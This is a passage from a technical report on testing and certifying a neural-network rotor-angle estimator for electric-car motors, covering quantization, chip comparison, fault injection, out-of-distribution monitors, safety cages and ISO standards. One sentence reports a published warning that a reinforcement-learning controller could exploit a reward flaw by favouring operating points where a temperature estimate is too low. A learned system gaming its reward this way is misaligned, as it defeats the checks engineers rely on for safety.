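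Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, handle rounding and clamping in a single step. On a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, their more precise method gave bounds on average 70 to 85 percent narrower than those from the first stage of Zhang and colleagues' tool, and took 65 to 80 percent less time, but only for the two smallest input regions. If the inputs had 8 bits, as in the earlier study, these regions let each input vary by about 1.2 and 2.4 percent of its range. The older method gave tighter bounds for larger regions, so it may still be the better choice for a sensor error of 5 percent.

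### Comparing the original with the chip

Engineers find mistakes in the compiled code by back-to-back testing, in which they give the same recorded inputs to the original network and to the code on the chip and compare the outputs. Neither a fixed-point simulation nor a proof about the fixed-point model can reveal these mistakes. MathWorks' *Code Verification and Validation with PIL Using PPU* describes processor-in-the-loop testing, in which the generated code runs on an AURIX TC4x board, which returns its results to the desktop computer for comparison with the simulation. MathWorks' *PIL Simulation Using nSIM Simulator* uses a simulated processor instead, which is useful before the board is available.

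This test can measure the error that the white paper assumed away. MathWorks includes the test in its rotor-position example, where the code generator replaces standard functions with optimised ones from the chip's library. The example has two implementations of the network, one written by hand and one based on a standard software block, with a separate test for each. A carmaker would have to test the implementation that goes into the vehicle.

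Developers should compare the chip's outputs with those of the original network in the framework where they trained it. If they compare the chip only with a simulation of the imported network, they miss any error from the import. They can do a stricter check by comparing the chip with the standalone fixed-point model. Integer arithmetic is exact, so if both versions use the same rounding rules, their outputs should match to the last bit, and any difference indicates a fault in the code.

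MathWorks' *Code Verification Using PIL Simulation on Infineon AURIX TC4x Microcontrollers* combines this kind of testing with tests derived from requirements, and measures code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have executed. Its example is part of a battery system that switches between states such as standby. Coverage is informative there because different inputs run different parts of the program. A feed-forward neural network executes nearly the same instructions for every input, so a few samples can cover almost all of its code and still reveal little about its accuracy.

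### Does the answer arrive in time?

Scholz and colleagues recommend designing for real-time operation but publish no execution times for the rotor-position model. Gecic and Garcia demonstrated a rotor-position network running in real time on the TC4x. The MathWorks configuration with six layers of 36 neurons takes a short window of past samples as input and needs about 8,000 multiplications per estimate, or 80 million a second at the illustrative rate of 10,000 estimates a second.

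The calculation time of a feed-forward network should vary little, because the number of multiplications is always the same, but waiting times can vary more. In MathWorks' design, one processor core collects the currents and voltages, sends them to the parallel processing unit over a data channel and receives the angle back. The unit may also be handling other requests, since MIPS supplies a dispatcher that schedules requests from the chip's main processors.

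Engineers can measure the network's execution time with a timer on the chip, as in MathWorks' *PIL Simulation for AUTOSAR Software Component with Infineon AURIX TC4x Microcontrollers*. They also need to measure the delay between the current measurement and the controller's use of the angle, with all other software running. The longest delay matters more than the average because, in the earlier example of a motor with four pole pairs, a delay of 21 microseconds used up the whole 3-degree tolerance.

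### When a bit gets stuck

Code that is correct and runs on time still gives wrong answers if a hardware fault corrupts its data. Skoglund and colleagues studied this by deliberately inserting faults (fault injection) in an existing recurrent network that estimates a battery's state of charge. The network works well at 25 °C and calculates each estimate from 300 time steps of voltage, current and temperature, which the software scales to between 0 and 1.

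The researchers altered the recorded inputs before giving them to the network. In each experiment they chose one bit of one input and held it at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge cycle. They did this for bits 3 to 64 of the 64-bit floating-point numbers, giving 372 combinations of bit, input and fault. They then compared the network's estimates with those from the unaltered data.

The effect of a stuck bit depends on its position. Bit 1 is the sign, bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent $E$, and the other 52 bits hold the fraction $f$:

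$$x = \pm(1 + f) \times 2^{E - 1023}$$

Changing an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by a power of two, while changing a fraction bit only adds or subtracts a limited amount. An input of 0.8 shows the difference:

| Fault | Value the network receives |
|---|---|
| Bit 2 stuck at 1 | About $10^{308}$ |
| Bit 3 stuck at 0 | Practically 0 |
| Bit 3 stuck at 1 | 0.8, because the bit is already 1 |
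| Bit 11 stuck at 0 | 0.2 |
| Bit 12 stuck at 1 | 1.6 |
| Bit 13 stuck at 0 | 0.55 |
| Bit 64 stuck at 0 or 1 | 0.8, with a change of at most about $10^{-16}$ |

Skoglund and colleagues left out the first two bits because faults in them could produce numbers large enough to trigger exceptions in the program. Among the remaining bits, voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Exponent bits stuck at 0 caused significant errors. Bits 3 to 10 stuck at 1 had no effect because they were already 1, and the influence of the fraction bits fell rapidly from one bit to the next.

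The same fault could be harmless at one state of charge and serious at another. When bit 11 of the voltage was stuck at 1, the fault began to matter below about 44 percent charge. The scaled voltage falls below 0.5 as the battery discharges, and the fault then turns 0.4, for example, into 1.6. A test with a fully charged battery would have missed this fault.

Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature data more than they changed the other inputs, but the errors in temperature had the least effect on the estimates. The researchers attribute this to how the network weights its inputs. Temperature stayed nearly constant during the discharge, so the network may have learned to rely on it very little. A network trained over a wide range of temperatures could react differently.

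The experiment shows which bits are sensitive, but not which faults are dangerous. Skoglund and colleagues say the most dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because it can lead to overcharging. But they report root mean square errors and absolute deviations, which do not distinguish low estimates from high ones. They also cover only discharging and set no limit on the acceptable error.

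These results do not transfer directly to a motor controller that uses fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. In a 16-bit number with 14 fractional bits, each bit has a constant weight: −2 for the sign bit, then 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. A stuck bit either changes the value by its weight or leaves it unchanged. If an estimator infers the angle from a current vector of length 1, an error of more than 0.052 in one component can exceed the 3-degree tolerance. Only the six highest bits have weights that large. At light load the vector is shorter, so errors in lower bits can also exceed the tolerance.

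A motor test should also insert the fault where it would occur. A current sensor's reading typically reaches the software as an integer from an analogue-to-digital converter, so the error from a stuck bit in that integer passes through the scaling and the Clarke transform before it reaches the network. A whole reading that freezes at a plausible value is a different fault and needs its own test.

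Skoglund and colleagues altered only the inputs. A fault can also damage the network's stored weights, and the error then persists until the software reloads them. The MathWorks configuration has about 8,000 weights and constant terms. At 16 bits each, there are roughly 130,000 possible single-bit errors, few enough for engineers to simulate every one on a selection of recorded inputs.

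## Which disturbances are left to run-time monitors, and do the monitors catch them?

Development tests show that the rotor-position model can't tolerate some disturbances by itself, mainly offsets, time shifts, strong noise and unfamiliar loads. Scholz and colleagues improve the model where they can and leave the remaining disturbances to run-time monitors.

Engineers have to validate the monitor as well as the model before release. The monitor could miss an offset, leaving the car with the failure found in testing, or it could react to healthy inputs and repeatedly switch off a working model.

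### Four ways to measure how unusual an input is

Scholz and colleagues tested four out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. Gecic and Garcia also built a detector of this kind for their rotor-position network. Each detector calculates a score for the input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input $x$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the training data:

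$$d_M = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the spread of each input and the correlations between inputs. Suppose two inputs each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5. The second is larger because the inputs normally rise and fall together, and at (1, −1) one is high while the other is low. With four inputs, the calculation takes about 20 multiplications.

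Diagonal distance is a lighter variant, which Scholz and colleagues base on the correlation between voltages and currents in this drive. They give no formula for it.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump $k$ on each of the $n$ training samples and averages their heights at the new input:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i)$$

A low value means that few training samples were near the input. In its basic form, the method compares every input with every stored sample. With 10,000 stored samples and 10,000 estimates a second, that is 100 million comparisons a second, which could easily take more computation than running the network.

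Histogram-based scores are calculated from how often each quantity fell into each range of values during training. An input looks unusual if its values fall into ranges that were rare during training. Because each quantity has its own histogram, the method can miss an odd combination of individually ordinary values.

According to *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, Mahalanobis distance assumes roughly elliptical data. But at constant load a motor's current vector traces a circle, so the mean lies at the centre, where there are no normal samples. If a detector uses only the two currents, every normal sample has a distance of 1.41. If both current sensors fail and read zero, the distance is 0, so the detector rates the fault as the most normal input possible.

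The usual statistical threshold also fails when the data lies on a circle. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes its threshold from the chi-squared distribution, which the squared distance follows if the data is Gaussian. For two inputs and a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, the threshold is a distance of 2.65. A current offset would have to reach 87 percent of the arrow's length to cross it, although 5.2 percent is enough to turn the arrow by 3 degrees. Engineers can set a tighter threshold from recordings, but it still has to accept the long arrows that occur at high load, so it can miss an offset at light load.

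### What the detectors caught

The table shows the approximate share of samples that each detector flagged. The first four rows are for the largest disturbance tested.

| Input | Desired alarms | Diagonal | Mahalanobis | Kernel density | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Many | 5% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| Time shift | Many | 5% | 78% | 75% | 65% |
| Gaussian noise | Many | 42% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
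| Gain | Few | 18% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| Load up to 0.005 | Few | Below 35% | Below 45% | Below 75% | Below 90% |
| No disturbance | Few | 0–2% | 0–3% | 0–3% | 0–3% |

No detector met every requirement. For bias, even the best one left about a third of the samples unflagged. Scholz and colleagues don't state the size of the largest disturbances, which may lie outside the robustness domain, and they give no detection rates for intermediate sizes. So the rates don't show whether alarms begin at the offset where the model starts to fail.

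The white paper's text lists gain both among the disturbances a detector should ignore and among those it should flag, while its table treats fewer alarms as better. Histograms rank as the worst detector if gain is harmless and the best if it is not. The text also names two different detectors as best for noise, diagonal distance in one passage and histograms in another. Histograms did far better by the published rates.

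The four detectors rank in the same order for bias, noise, gain and load, with diagonal distance raising the fewest alarms and histograms the most. Much of the difference between them may be how readily they raise an alarm, since a detector that reacts strongly to offsets also reacts strongly to harmless gain errors.

Time shift is the exception. Its alarm rates of 65 to 78 percent suggest that the script shifted currents and voltages relative to each other. If it had delayed them together, every sample would still have been normal, only late, and the alarm rate would have stayed near its undisturbed level. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Mahalanobis distance misses anomalies that leave the overall distribution of values unchanged. If so, all four detectors would miss a delay common to all inputs,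 although it makes the angle just as outdated.

The detectors flagged at most 3 percent of samples when the data contained omissions, constant faults or short faults. Scholz and colleagues consider this acceptable because the model withstood those faults. But the script altered only about 1 percent of the data, so even a perfect detector would have raised the share of flagged samples by about one percentage point.

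### Setting the threshold

A stricter threshold catches more disturbances but also raises more false alarms. At an illustrative 10,000 estimates a second, a 3% false-alarm rate means 300 false alarms a second. The published limits for normal loads permit far more false alarms than that.

Scholz and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each detector and each disturbance. No one can know in advance which disturbance a car will encounter, so a detector needs one threshold for all of them. The most sensitive threshold would preserve the published detection rates, but it would bring the highest false-alarm rate and flag even more gain errors.

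Tuning a detector on the expected disturbance also makes it look better than it will be against an unexpected one. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested 24 monitors of image classifiers against nine threats, such as blurred images. Thresholds worked best when tuned on normal images and examples of the threat in question, and the researchers conclude that comparable results can't be expected without such examples. When the threat was unknown, tuning on normal images alone worked better than adding a mixture of other threats.

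The tuning goal matters too. Tuning for the F1 score, a common goal, produced thresholds that rejected every sample in 116 of 864 experiments. Dang and colleagues therefore also used the geometric mean of the share of errors that the monitor catches and the share of correct outputs that it accepts. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

### Unusual inputs and wrong estimates

Unusual inputs don't always lead to wrong estimates. For example, the model handles gain errors of up to 5 percent well. A network can also be wrong on inputs that look ordinary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates conditions outside the operational design domain from gaps inside it, which can come from missing data or from poor learning. If the training data covers a region well but the network learned it badly,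 a detector that compares inputs with that data has no basis for raising an alarm there.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector for image classifiers. Even when the unusual images showed objects the classifier had never learned, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the classifier's errors in most cases, because those errors occurred on ordinary images. When the unusual images were blurred or brightened, it also rejected many correct answers.

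For the rotor-position model, a monitor should be judged by whether its alarms coincide with angle errors above 3 degrees, which the published rates don't show. If an offset puts 67 percent of estimates out of tolerance and a detector flags 65 percent of samples, the detector could have caught anywhere from 48 to 97 percent of the bad estimates, depending on the overlap. Guérin and colleagues also found that one type of monitor caught slightly more errors when they left the classifier's mistakes out of the monitor's training data. A motor developer could likewise leave out recorded samples on which the network's angle was wrong.

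### How quickly does an alarm come?

A drive can't switch to a fallback at every flagged sample, so its software would have to count flags over a short window. Counting makes a weak detector more useful against a lasting disturbance, but it delays the switch.

Suppose a detector flags 3 percent of undisturbed samples and 20 percent of samples with an offset, as Mahalanobis distance did at the largest bias, and the flags are independent.

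| Rule for the fallback | False alarms | Time to detect the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 12 flags among 100 samples | One every 3.5 minutes | Within 10 ms, in 99% of cases |
| 60 flags among 500 samples | Practically none | About 30 ms |

In practice, a monitor's flags come in clusters. An offset lengthens the current vector on one side of its circle and shortens it on the other, so flags may appear in the same part of every electrical cycle. False alarms may cluster during a load step. Engineers therefore have to measure the detection and false-alarm rates on whole windows of recorded data. For slow drift, they can also use a detector that adds up small deviations over time, such as the one in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility*.

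The monitor has to detect the error early enough for the fallback to take over, and the time available depends on how fast the error grows. Scholz and colleagues allow the motor's speed to deviate for 10 milliseconds, so a 30-millisecond detection time could be too long. In the earlier example of unstable feedback, the angle error passed 90 degrees after 3.3 milliseconds.

### Simpler checks

Scholz and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection alone may not be enough, and suggest system-level sanity checks for gain, bias and time shift. They don't specify the checks, but several can be based on the motor's physics.

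| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The three phase currents add up to zero | An offset in one sensor | Offsets that cancel, and any fault if the drive has only two sensors |
| Each current averages zero over an electrical cycle | An offset | Brief faults |
| The sine and cosine outputs form an arrow of length 1 | An inconsistent output | A wrong angle with consistent outputs |
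| The angle advances about as far as the speed predicts | A sudden jump | A slowly growing error |
| Each measurement has a recent time stamp | A late sample | A delay before the time stamp |

Engineers need to test the averaging check on a running motor, because the detection rates in the white paper come from altered recordings, in which the current controllers couldn't react to the false reading. In a running motor, the controllers act on that reading and, if they are fast enough, push the measured current back towards a clean sine wave. The measured current then looks normal while the real current carries the offset.

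A conventional angle estimator can run alongside the network to check it. If the network should stay within 3 degrees of the true angle and the conventional estimator within 5, their estimates can differ by 8 degrees when neither is faulty. If the alarm is set at 8 degrees, it is certain to trigger only when the network's error exceeds 13 degrees. In a surface-magnet motor, an error of 13 degrees is still far below the angles at which torque collapses, so a fairly coarse estimator can guard against the worst errors.

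Other monitors check the torque itself. *Research on Motor Safety Monitoring Control for Powertrain Control System* (Jing, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts torque from the current signal and compares the motor's torque with the allowable value. It also checks the direction of rotation against the torque and the gear lever. If a check fails, the system moves to a safe state.

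A torque monitor that works from phase currents still needs a rotor angle. A power balance avoids this:

$$T \approx \frac{V_{\text{dc}} I_{\text{dc}} - P_{\text{loss}}}{\omega}$$

Here $V_{\text{dc}}$ and $I_{\text{dc}}$ are the voltage and current on the battery side, $P_{\text{loss}}$ is the estimated loss and $\omega$ is the shaft speed, which can come from the wheel-speed sensors. If the battery supplies 50 kilowatts, 3 kilowatts are lost and the shaft turns at 6000 revolutions per minute, the torque is about 75 newton-metres. If the torque reversed at that speed, power would normally flow back into the battery. The calculation becomes unreliable at low speed, but the rotor-position model doesn't work there anyway.

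### The safety cage

Skoglund and colleagues describe a safety cage, in which a simpler, conventional component blocks a complex learned model's output when that output leaves a safe range. Engineers can then place the strictest safety requirements on the simpler component, which is easier to verify.

This works only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the model. Otherwise some of the safety requirements still apply to the model, and its developers have to show that it meets them. For example, a torque monitor can't protect the magnets when the model underestimates their temperature, because a motor can overheat while delivering exactly the torque the driver requested.

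The cage also fails if one faulty sensor misleads both the network and the monitor. In the general pattern, both receive the same input signals. In the battery example, the monitor is meant to prevent the battery from overheating uncontrollably. It and the network both use voltage and temperature, so a stuck voltage reading could make both fail.

An offset in a phase-current sensor can affect the network, a conventional estimator and a torque prediction based on phase currents, so agreement between the three may mean little. For each sensor fault that could cause a hazard, engineers should find at least one monitor that doesn't depend on that sensor, or a check that detects the fault directly.

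The final test has to include the fallback. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the availability lost in such a comparison. For a motor, engineers could count the dangerous torque errors that the monitor prevented, those that still occurred and the times it shut down a healthy drive. Skoglund and colleagues leave evaluating their monitor to future work, and Scholz and colleagues report alarm rates but no test of what the drive does after an alarm.

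## How do these tests fit into the ISO safety process?

A carmaker has to connect its test results to the hazards they should rule out. Each hazard needs a requirement, and each requirement needs a test or analysis that checks it. ISO 26262 describes how to do this for a car's electrical and electronic systems, but its software part assumes that people write a program from a complete specification.

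### Where ISO 26262 fits machine learning badly

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined where this assumption fails when training replaces programming and found problems in five areas: hazards, faults, training data, software architecture and the prescribed development techniques.

The most basic problem is that training data can't replace a specification. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to specify a component's behaviour completely and check each design step against the previous one, but a training set contains only some of the possible inputs. Perception tasks may have no complete specification, since nobody can write rules that cover every pedestrian. A rotor angle estimate is easier to specify. For example, engineers can require it to be within 3 degrees of the true angle at given speeds and loads, and test whether it is.

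This advantage can also make a neural network harder to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard could require conventional programming wherever engineers can specify a function completely. Conventional estimators of the rotor angle exist, so an assessor will probably ask why the drive needs a neural network. A good answer would be a measured benefit, such as a smaller angle error when the windings heat up.

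The concerns about architecture and hazards apply more to learned controllers. A network that turns raw currents into inverter commands would replace several components, whereas ISO 26262 relies on separate components that people can understand and check. Salay and colleagues advise against such end-to-end designs. They also warn that reinforcement learning can exploit a flaw in the reward. For example, a controller that is penalised for a high estimated magnet temperature could learn to favour operating points where the temperature model's estimate is too low.

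Faults cause less difficulty because the established methods of failure analysis still apply. A network can have faults that a conventional program can't, such as a gap in its training set, but they lead to the same kind of failure, a wrong output for some input.

ISO 26262 also recommends development techniques for each ASIL. About 40 percent of the 34 techniques for individual software units make no sense for a trained model. One example is the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Other techniques apply unchanged, including fault injection and tests at the limits of the input range. Graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy, two ways of handling errors that the standard highly recommends for ASIL D, also apply unchanged. In a motor drive, graceful degradation could mean falling back to a simpler control method, and redundancy could mean adding a second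 angle estimator.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calculates what share of the standard's verification and testing methods remains usable for different kinds of component. It counts a highly recommended method twice as much as a recommended one.

| Component | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
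| Specification, but people can't interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The rotor-position model has a specification, but nobody can read its behaviour from its weights. Nearly all the testing methods therefore still apply, while most verification methods, such as inspections and walk-throughs, do not. The 26 percent figure may be slightly pessimistic for a small motor network. Salay and Czarnecki argue that even interpreting formal verification results requires an understanding of the implementation, but a proof that the angle error stays below 3 degrees needs little interpretation.

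The 2017 analysis used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, which the 2018 edition replaced. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* lists guidance on model-based development and software safety analysis among the main changes. According to Scholz and colleagues, the standard still does not address failures specific to AI models, such as those caused by inadequate data.

### What each standard covers

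| Standard | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions caused by random hardware faults or by systematic errors in hardware and software | A memory fault changes one of the network's weights |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a malfunction because the specification or the performance is insufficient, and foreseeable misuse | A driver-assistance camera misses a pedestrian in low sun |
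| ISO/PAS 8800 | Unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by AI elements, through insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors | The network gives a wrong angle at a load that was rare in its training data |

ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) fills many of the gaps that Salay and colleagues found. It treats a dataset much like software, with its own requirements, design, implementation and safety analysis. Other clauses explain how to derive safety requirements for supervised learning, choose metrics and thresholds, select protective measures and build an assurance argument. The specification focuses on machine learning but does not go into particular methods such as deep neural networks. Engineers still have to derive figures such as 3 degrees or 95 percent from their own motor drive.

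### Does a motor drive need ISO 21448?

Scholz and colleagues combine all three standards in one lifecycle. Skoglund and colleagues use only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for their battery-charge estimator and consider these two sufficient for any system without complex sensors such as cameras, lidar or radar.

The official scope of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), supports Skoglund and colleagues. The standard applies where safety depends on situational awareness that the system gets from complex sensors and processing algorithms. Two current sensors and a rotor angle hardly fit that description. Wrong outputs that occur when nothing is broken, which ISO 21448 would otherwise cover, fall under "output insufficiencies" in ISO/PAS 8800.

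The white paper's approach is still useful in practice. Scholz and colleagues take from ISO 21448 the idea of a triggering condition, a specific situation that exposes a weakness in a system that is working as designed. A restart with hot magnets is a triggering condition for a temperature model that begins at ambient temperature, and a search limited to broken parts would miss it. Simkin (2023) notes in *AI and Functional Safety* that ISO 21448 also has an annex section on the implications of machine learning. A motor developer can use these methods without claiming conformity with the standard.

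ISO 21448 can also affect the drive indirectly. It covers emergency interventions and automated driving from level 1 upwards, which includes adaptive cruise control. If one of these functions commands torque, its safety analysis may add requirements for the motor, such as how quickly torque must fall.

### The standards in late 2026

All three standards are under revision, but the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* on 14 October 2026, so voting runs until early January 2027. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* entered its ballot on the same day. In January 2024, the certification company UL Solutions predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* that the third edition would not appear until 2027, and listed artificial intelligence among the topics the new edition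 needed to cover. The draft of Part 8 exempts systems already under development when the new edition comes out, so a motor project that starts now could finish under the 2018 edition.

The second edition of ISO 21448 is at an earlier stage. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists it as a working draft since 3 July 2026, with the same restriction to complex sensors.

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster and with less consensus than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and abandoned a plan for a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full standard, ISO 8800, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will contain definitions and concepts, and Part 2 will contain general requirements for any AI technology. Detailed requirements for machine learning are due in later parts.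 An ISO standard usually takes about three years to develop, so ISO/PAS 8800 is likely to remain the main reference for motor networks for some time.

*Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, two technical reports from the German standards institute DIN, may offer more specific help. DIN says work on both began on 2 June 2026.

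### Which parts of the drive fall under which standard?

According to Skoglund and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, but not the whole motor drive. The AI system can include ordinary code that prepares the inputs or processes the outputs. That code still falls under ISO 26262, as does the complete vehicle function.

For the rotor-position model, ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the network, its training data and its requirements. ISO 26262 applies to the current sensors, the Clarke transform, the arctangent that turns the outputs into an angle, the current controllers and the inverter. It also applies to a torque monitor based on physical equations. An out-of-distribution detector is harder to classify. Mahalanobis distance is an ordinary formula, but its mean and covariance come from training data, so it would be sensible to apply the data requirements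 of ISO/PAS 8800 to it as well.

Mistakes can go undetected at this boundary. Suppose the developers divided the currents by 300 amperes before training, but the vehicle's software divides them by 320. The network meets its requirements and the scaling code meets its specification, but the network receives currents that are 6 percent too small, outside the 5 percent gain range in the white paper. Only testing the two parts together or reviewing the interface between them reveals the mismatch.

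### From a vehicle hazard to a model test

ISO 26262 arranges development in a V. On the way down, engineers break a vehicle-level goal into more detailed requirements. On the way up, they test the parts, the assembled system and finally the vehicle, each against the requirements of its level. Scholz and colleagues keep this structure and add the design, training and verification of the AI model near the bottom.

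This example traces one requirement down the V, using the illustrative motor from earlier. The motor has a torque limit of 90 newton-metres and drives, through a 9:1 gear, wheels that roll 2 metres per turn. Suppose the safety goal is that a fault must never change the acceleration of a 1,500-kilogram car by more than 0.5 metres per second squared. That change corresponds to 750 newtons at the road, 239 newton-metres at the wheels and about 26 newton-metres at the motor.

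At full torque, 26 newton-metres is 29 percent of the command. For a motor with surface magnets, the cosine formula gives a permitted angle error of about 45 degrees. If the magnets are buried and $(L_q - L_d)\,i_q^*$ is half of $\lambda$, the permitted error is only about 26 degrees in the worse direction.

| Level | Requirement | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | No unwanted change in acceleration above 0.5 m/s² | Tests in the car |
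| Drive | Torque within 26 newton-metres of the command | Hardware-in-the-loop and bench tests |
| Angle used by the controller | Error never above 26 degrees | Closed-loop tests with the monitor and fallback |
| Model | Error within 3 degrees for at least 95% of samples at each speed and load, under every listed disturbance | Accuracy and perturbation tests |
| Data | Recordings cover every permitted speed, load and temperature, with separate drives for training and testing | Coverage and data checks |

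The model's limit of 3 degrees describes good ordinary performance, while the controller's limit of 26 degrees must hold even when the model fails. In the earlier example of two estimators, the alarm is certain to trigger once the network's error exceeds 13 degrees. With the unstable feedback from the closed-loop example, the error would then grow from 13 to more than 26 degrees in six control cycles, or 0.6 milliseconds. The limit on the angle therefore also limits how long the monitor can take to react, although engineers would normally add a permitted duration to the safety goal, which gives the monitor more time.

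A requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it comes from, so if the goal is rated ASIL D, the angle requirement initially is too. A safety cage lets engineers assign the 26-degree limit to a simpler monitor at ASIL D, but only if that monitor catches every dangerous failure of the network.

### What if the model fails a test?

If the model can't meet its requirement, the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 allows engineers to change the requirement or the surrounding system, so development does not always run straight down and up the V. According to Skoglund and colleagues, engineers respond to a failed test by evaluating the risk, looking for the root cause in the requirements, the data or the model's design, and then choosing a countermeasure.

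Suppose a network fails because of offsets in the current sensors' readings. The engineers calculate the resulting torque error and trace the failure to the network's single-sample input. They then add a zero reading before each drive and narrow the offset range in the model's requirement so that it covers only the remaining drift. This is legitimate if measurements on hot sensors support the smaller range, but otherwise it only makes the test easier.

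### Which test belongs to which stage?

The table below shows where the tests and analyses discussed so far fit into the combined lifecycle. The last column describes each document in plain words rather than by its official ISO title.

| Test or analysis | Stage | Resulting document |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Concept | List of hazards and safety goals, each with an ASIL |
| Drive simulation with deliberately wrong angles | System design | Technical safety requirements with limits on size and duration |
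| Coverage check, separation of whole drives | Data preparation | Dataset specification and verification report |
| Accuracy on undisturbed recordings | Model verification | Accuracy report for each speed, load and temperature |
| Perturbation tests, worst-case search | Model verification | Robustness report with ranges, units and largest errors |
| Formal bounds, for which ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives guidance | Model verification | Proof for a stated input set and exact weights |
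| Comparison of the original network with the chip | Software integration | Back-to-back test report |
| Execution time, stuck bits | Hardware and software integration | Timing and fault-injection reports |
| Monitor and fallback tests | System integration | Report on missed errors, false alarms and reaction times |
| Closed-loop simulation, hardware-in-the-loop, motor bench | System integration | Integration test report |
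| Driving tests | Vehicle validation | Safety validation report |
| Checks on cars in use | Operation | Field reports, which can trigger a new assessment |

Some tests belong to more than one stage. For example, engineers should repeat the perturbation tests after converting the model, and they should return to model verification whenever the weights change. Scholz and colleagues recommend assigning clear roles, such as data steward and model integrator, so that someone is responsible for the datasets and models as well as for the code.

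ISO 26262 also helps complete the list of disturbances. Skoglund and colleagues take four typical sensor failures from it: values out of range, an offset, a signal stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. The white paper's bias and constant-fault tests cover offsets and stuck signals. Its seven disturbances include neither oscillation nor out-of-range values, so a carmaker that used this list would have to add both.

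A virtual sensor can also fail in the same four ways. Its angle can freeze, have an offset or oscillate, and its sine and cosine can take values that no angle produces. Skoglund and colleagues apply this list to their battery-charge estimator and divide the failures between the monitor and the AI component.

### The assurance argument

An assurance argument connects these documents to the claim that the drive is acceptably safe. The corresponding term in ISO 26262 is "safety case", which Salay and Czarnecki describe as a documented argument that traces each requirement from its hazard to the test results. The argument must also give reasons to believe that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete, which no test result can show by itself.

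Take the claim that sensor drift will not push the angle error above 3 degrees. It depends on at least three supporting claims:

- In service, the sensor drifts no further than the range in the robustness test. Evidence comes from the data sheet and from measurements on hot sensors.
- The network meets the tolerance throughout that range. The robustness report supplies the evidence.
- The converted network on the chip behaves like the network in the test. This needs the back-to-back report and repeated perturbation tests.

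If the purchasing department later chooses a cheaper sensor with twice the drift, the robustness report remains correct but no longer supports the claim. A well-organised argument lets engineers find the affected claim and repeat the right tests, whereas the change could easily go unnoticed in a folder of separate reports.

ISO/PAS 8800 has separate guidance on categories of evidence, the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and evaluating the finished argument. Skoglund and colleagues propose an independent assessment that examines evidence from several test environments. For a motor network, the assessors would need the test scripts and recordings, not just a summary, because the choice of test data can change the result considerably.

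### Confidence in the tools

Training software, converters, compilers and test scripts can all introduce errors into the product or hide them. Part 8 of ISO 26262 therefore requires developers to assess their confidence in each software tool, based on whether a malfunction could have either effect and how likely they are to catch it. A tool needs formal qualification if a malfunction could introduce or hide an error and easily go unnoticed.

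A thorough comparison of the original network's outputs with the chip's is a strong check on a network converter, and can reduce or remove the need to qualify the converter.

Test scripts need the same scrutiny. For example, a script might calculate the angle from the ratio of sine to cosine, using the ordinary arctangent instead of the two-argument version. Angles 180 degrees apart have the same ratio, so the script would report no error when the estimate is 180 degrees wrong, which reverses the torque. Engineers can find such a mistake by giving the script estimates with known errors and checking its output.

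ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on tools that use AI. If an AI assistant writes the test script, engineers still have to establish confidence in the script under ISO 26262.

### A model developed for an unknown vehicle

Suppliers often develop a component before they know which car will use it. The ISO 26262 term for such a component is "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes requirements and conditions, develops the component to meet them, and hands over the assumptions with the component. The carmaker has to check each assumption when integrating the component.

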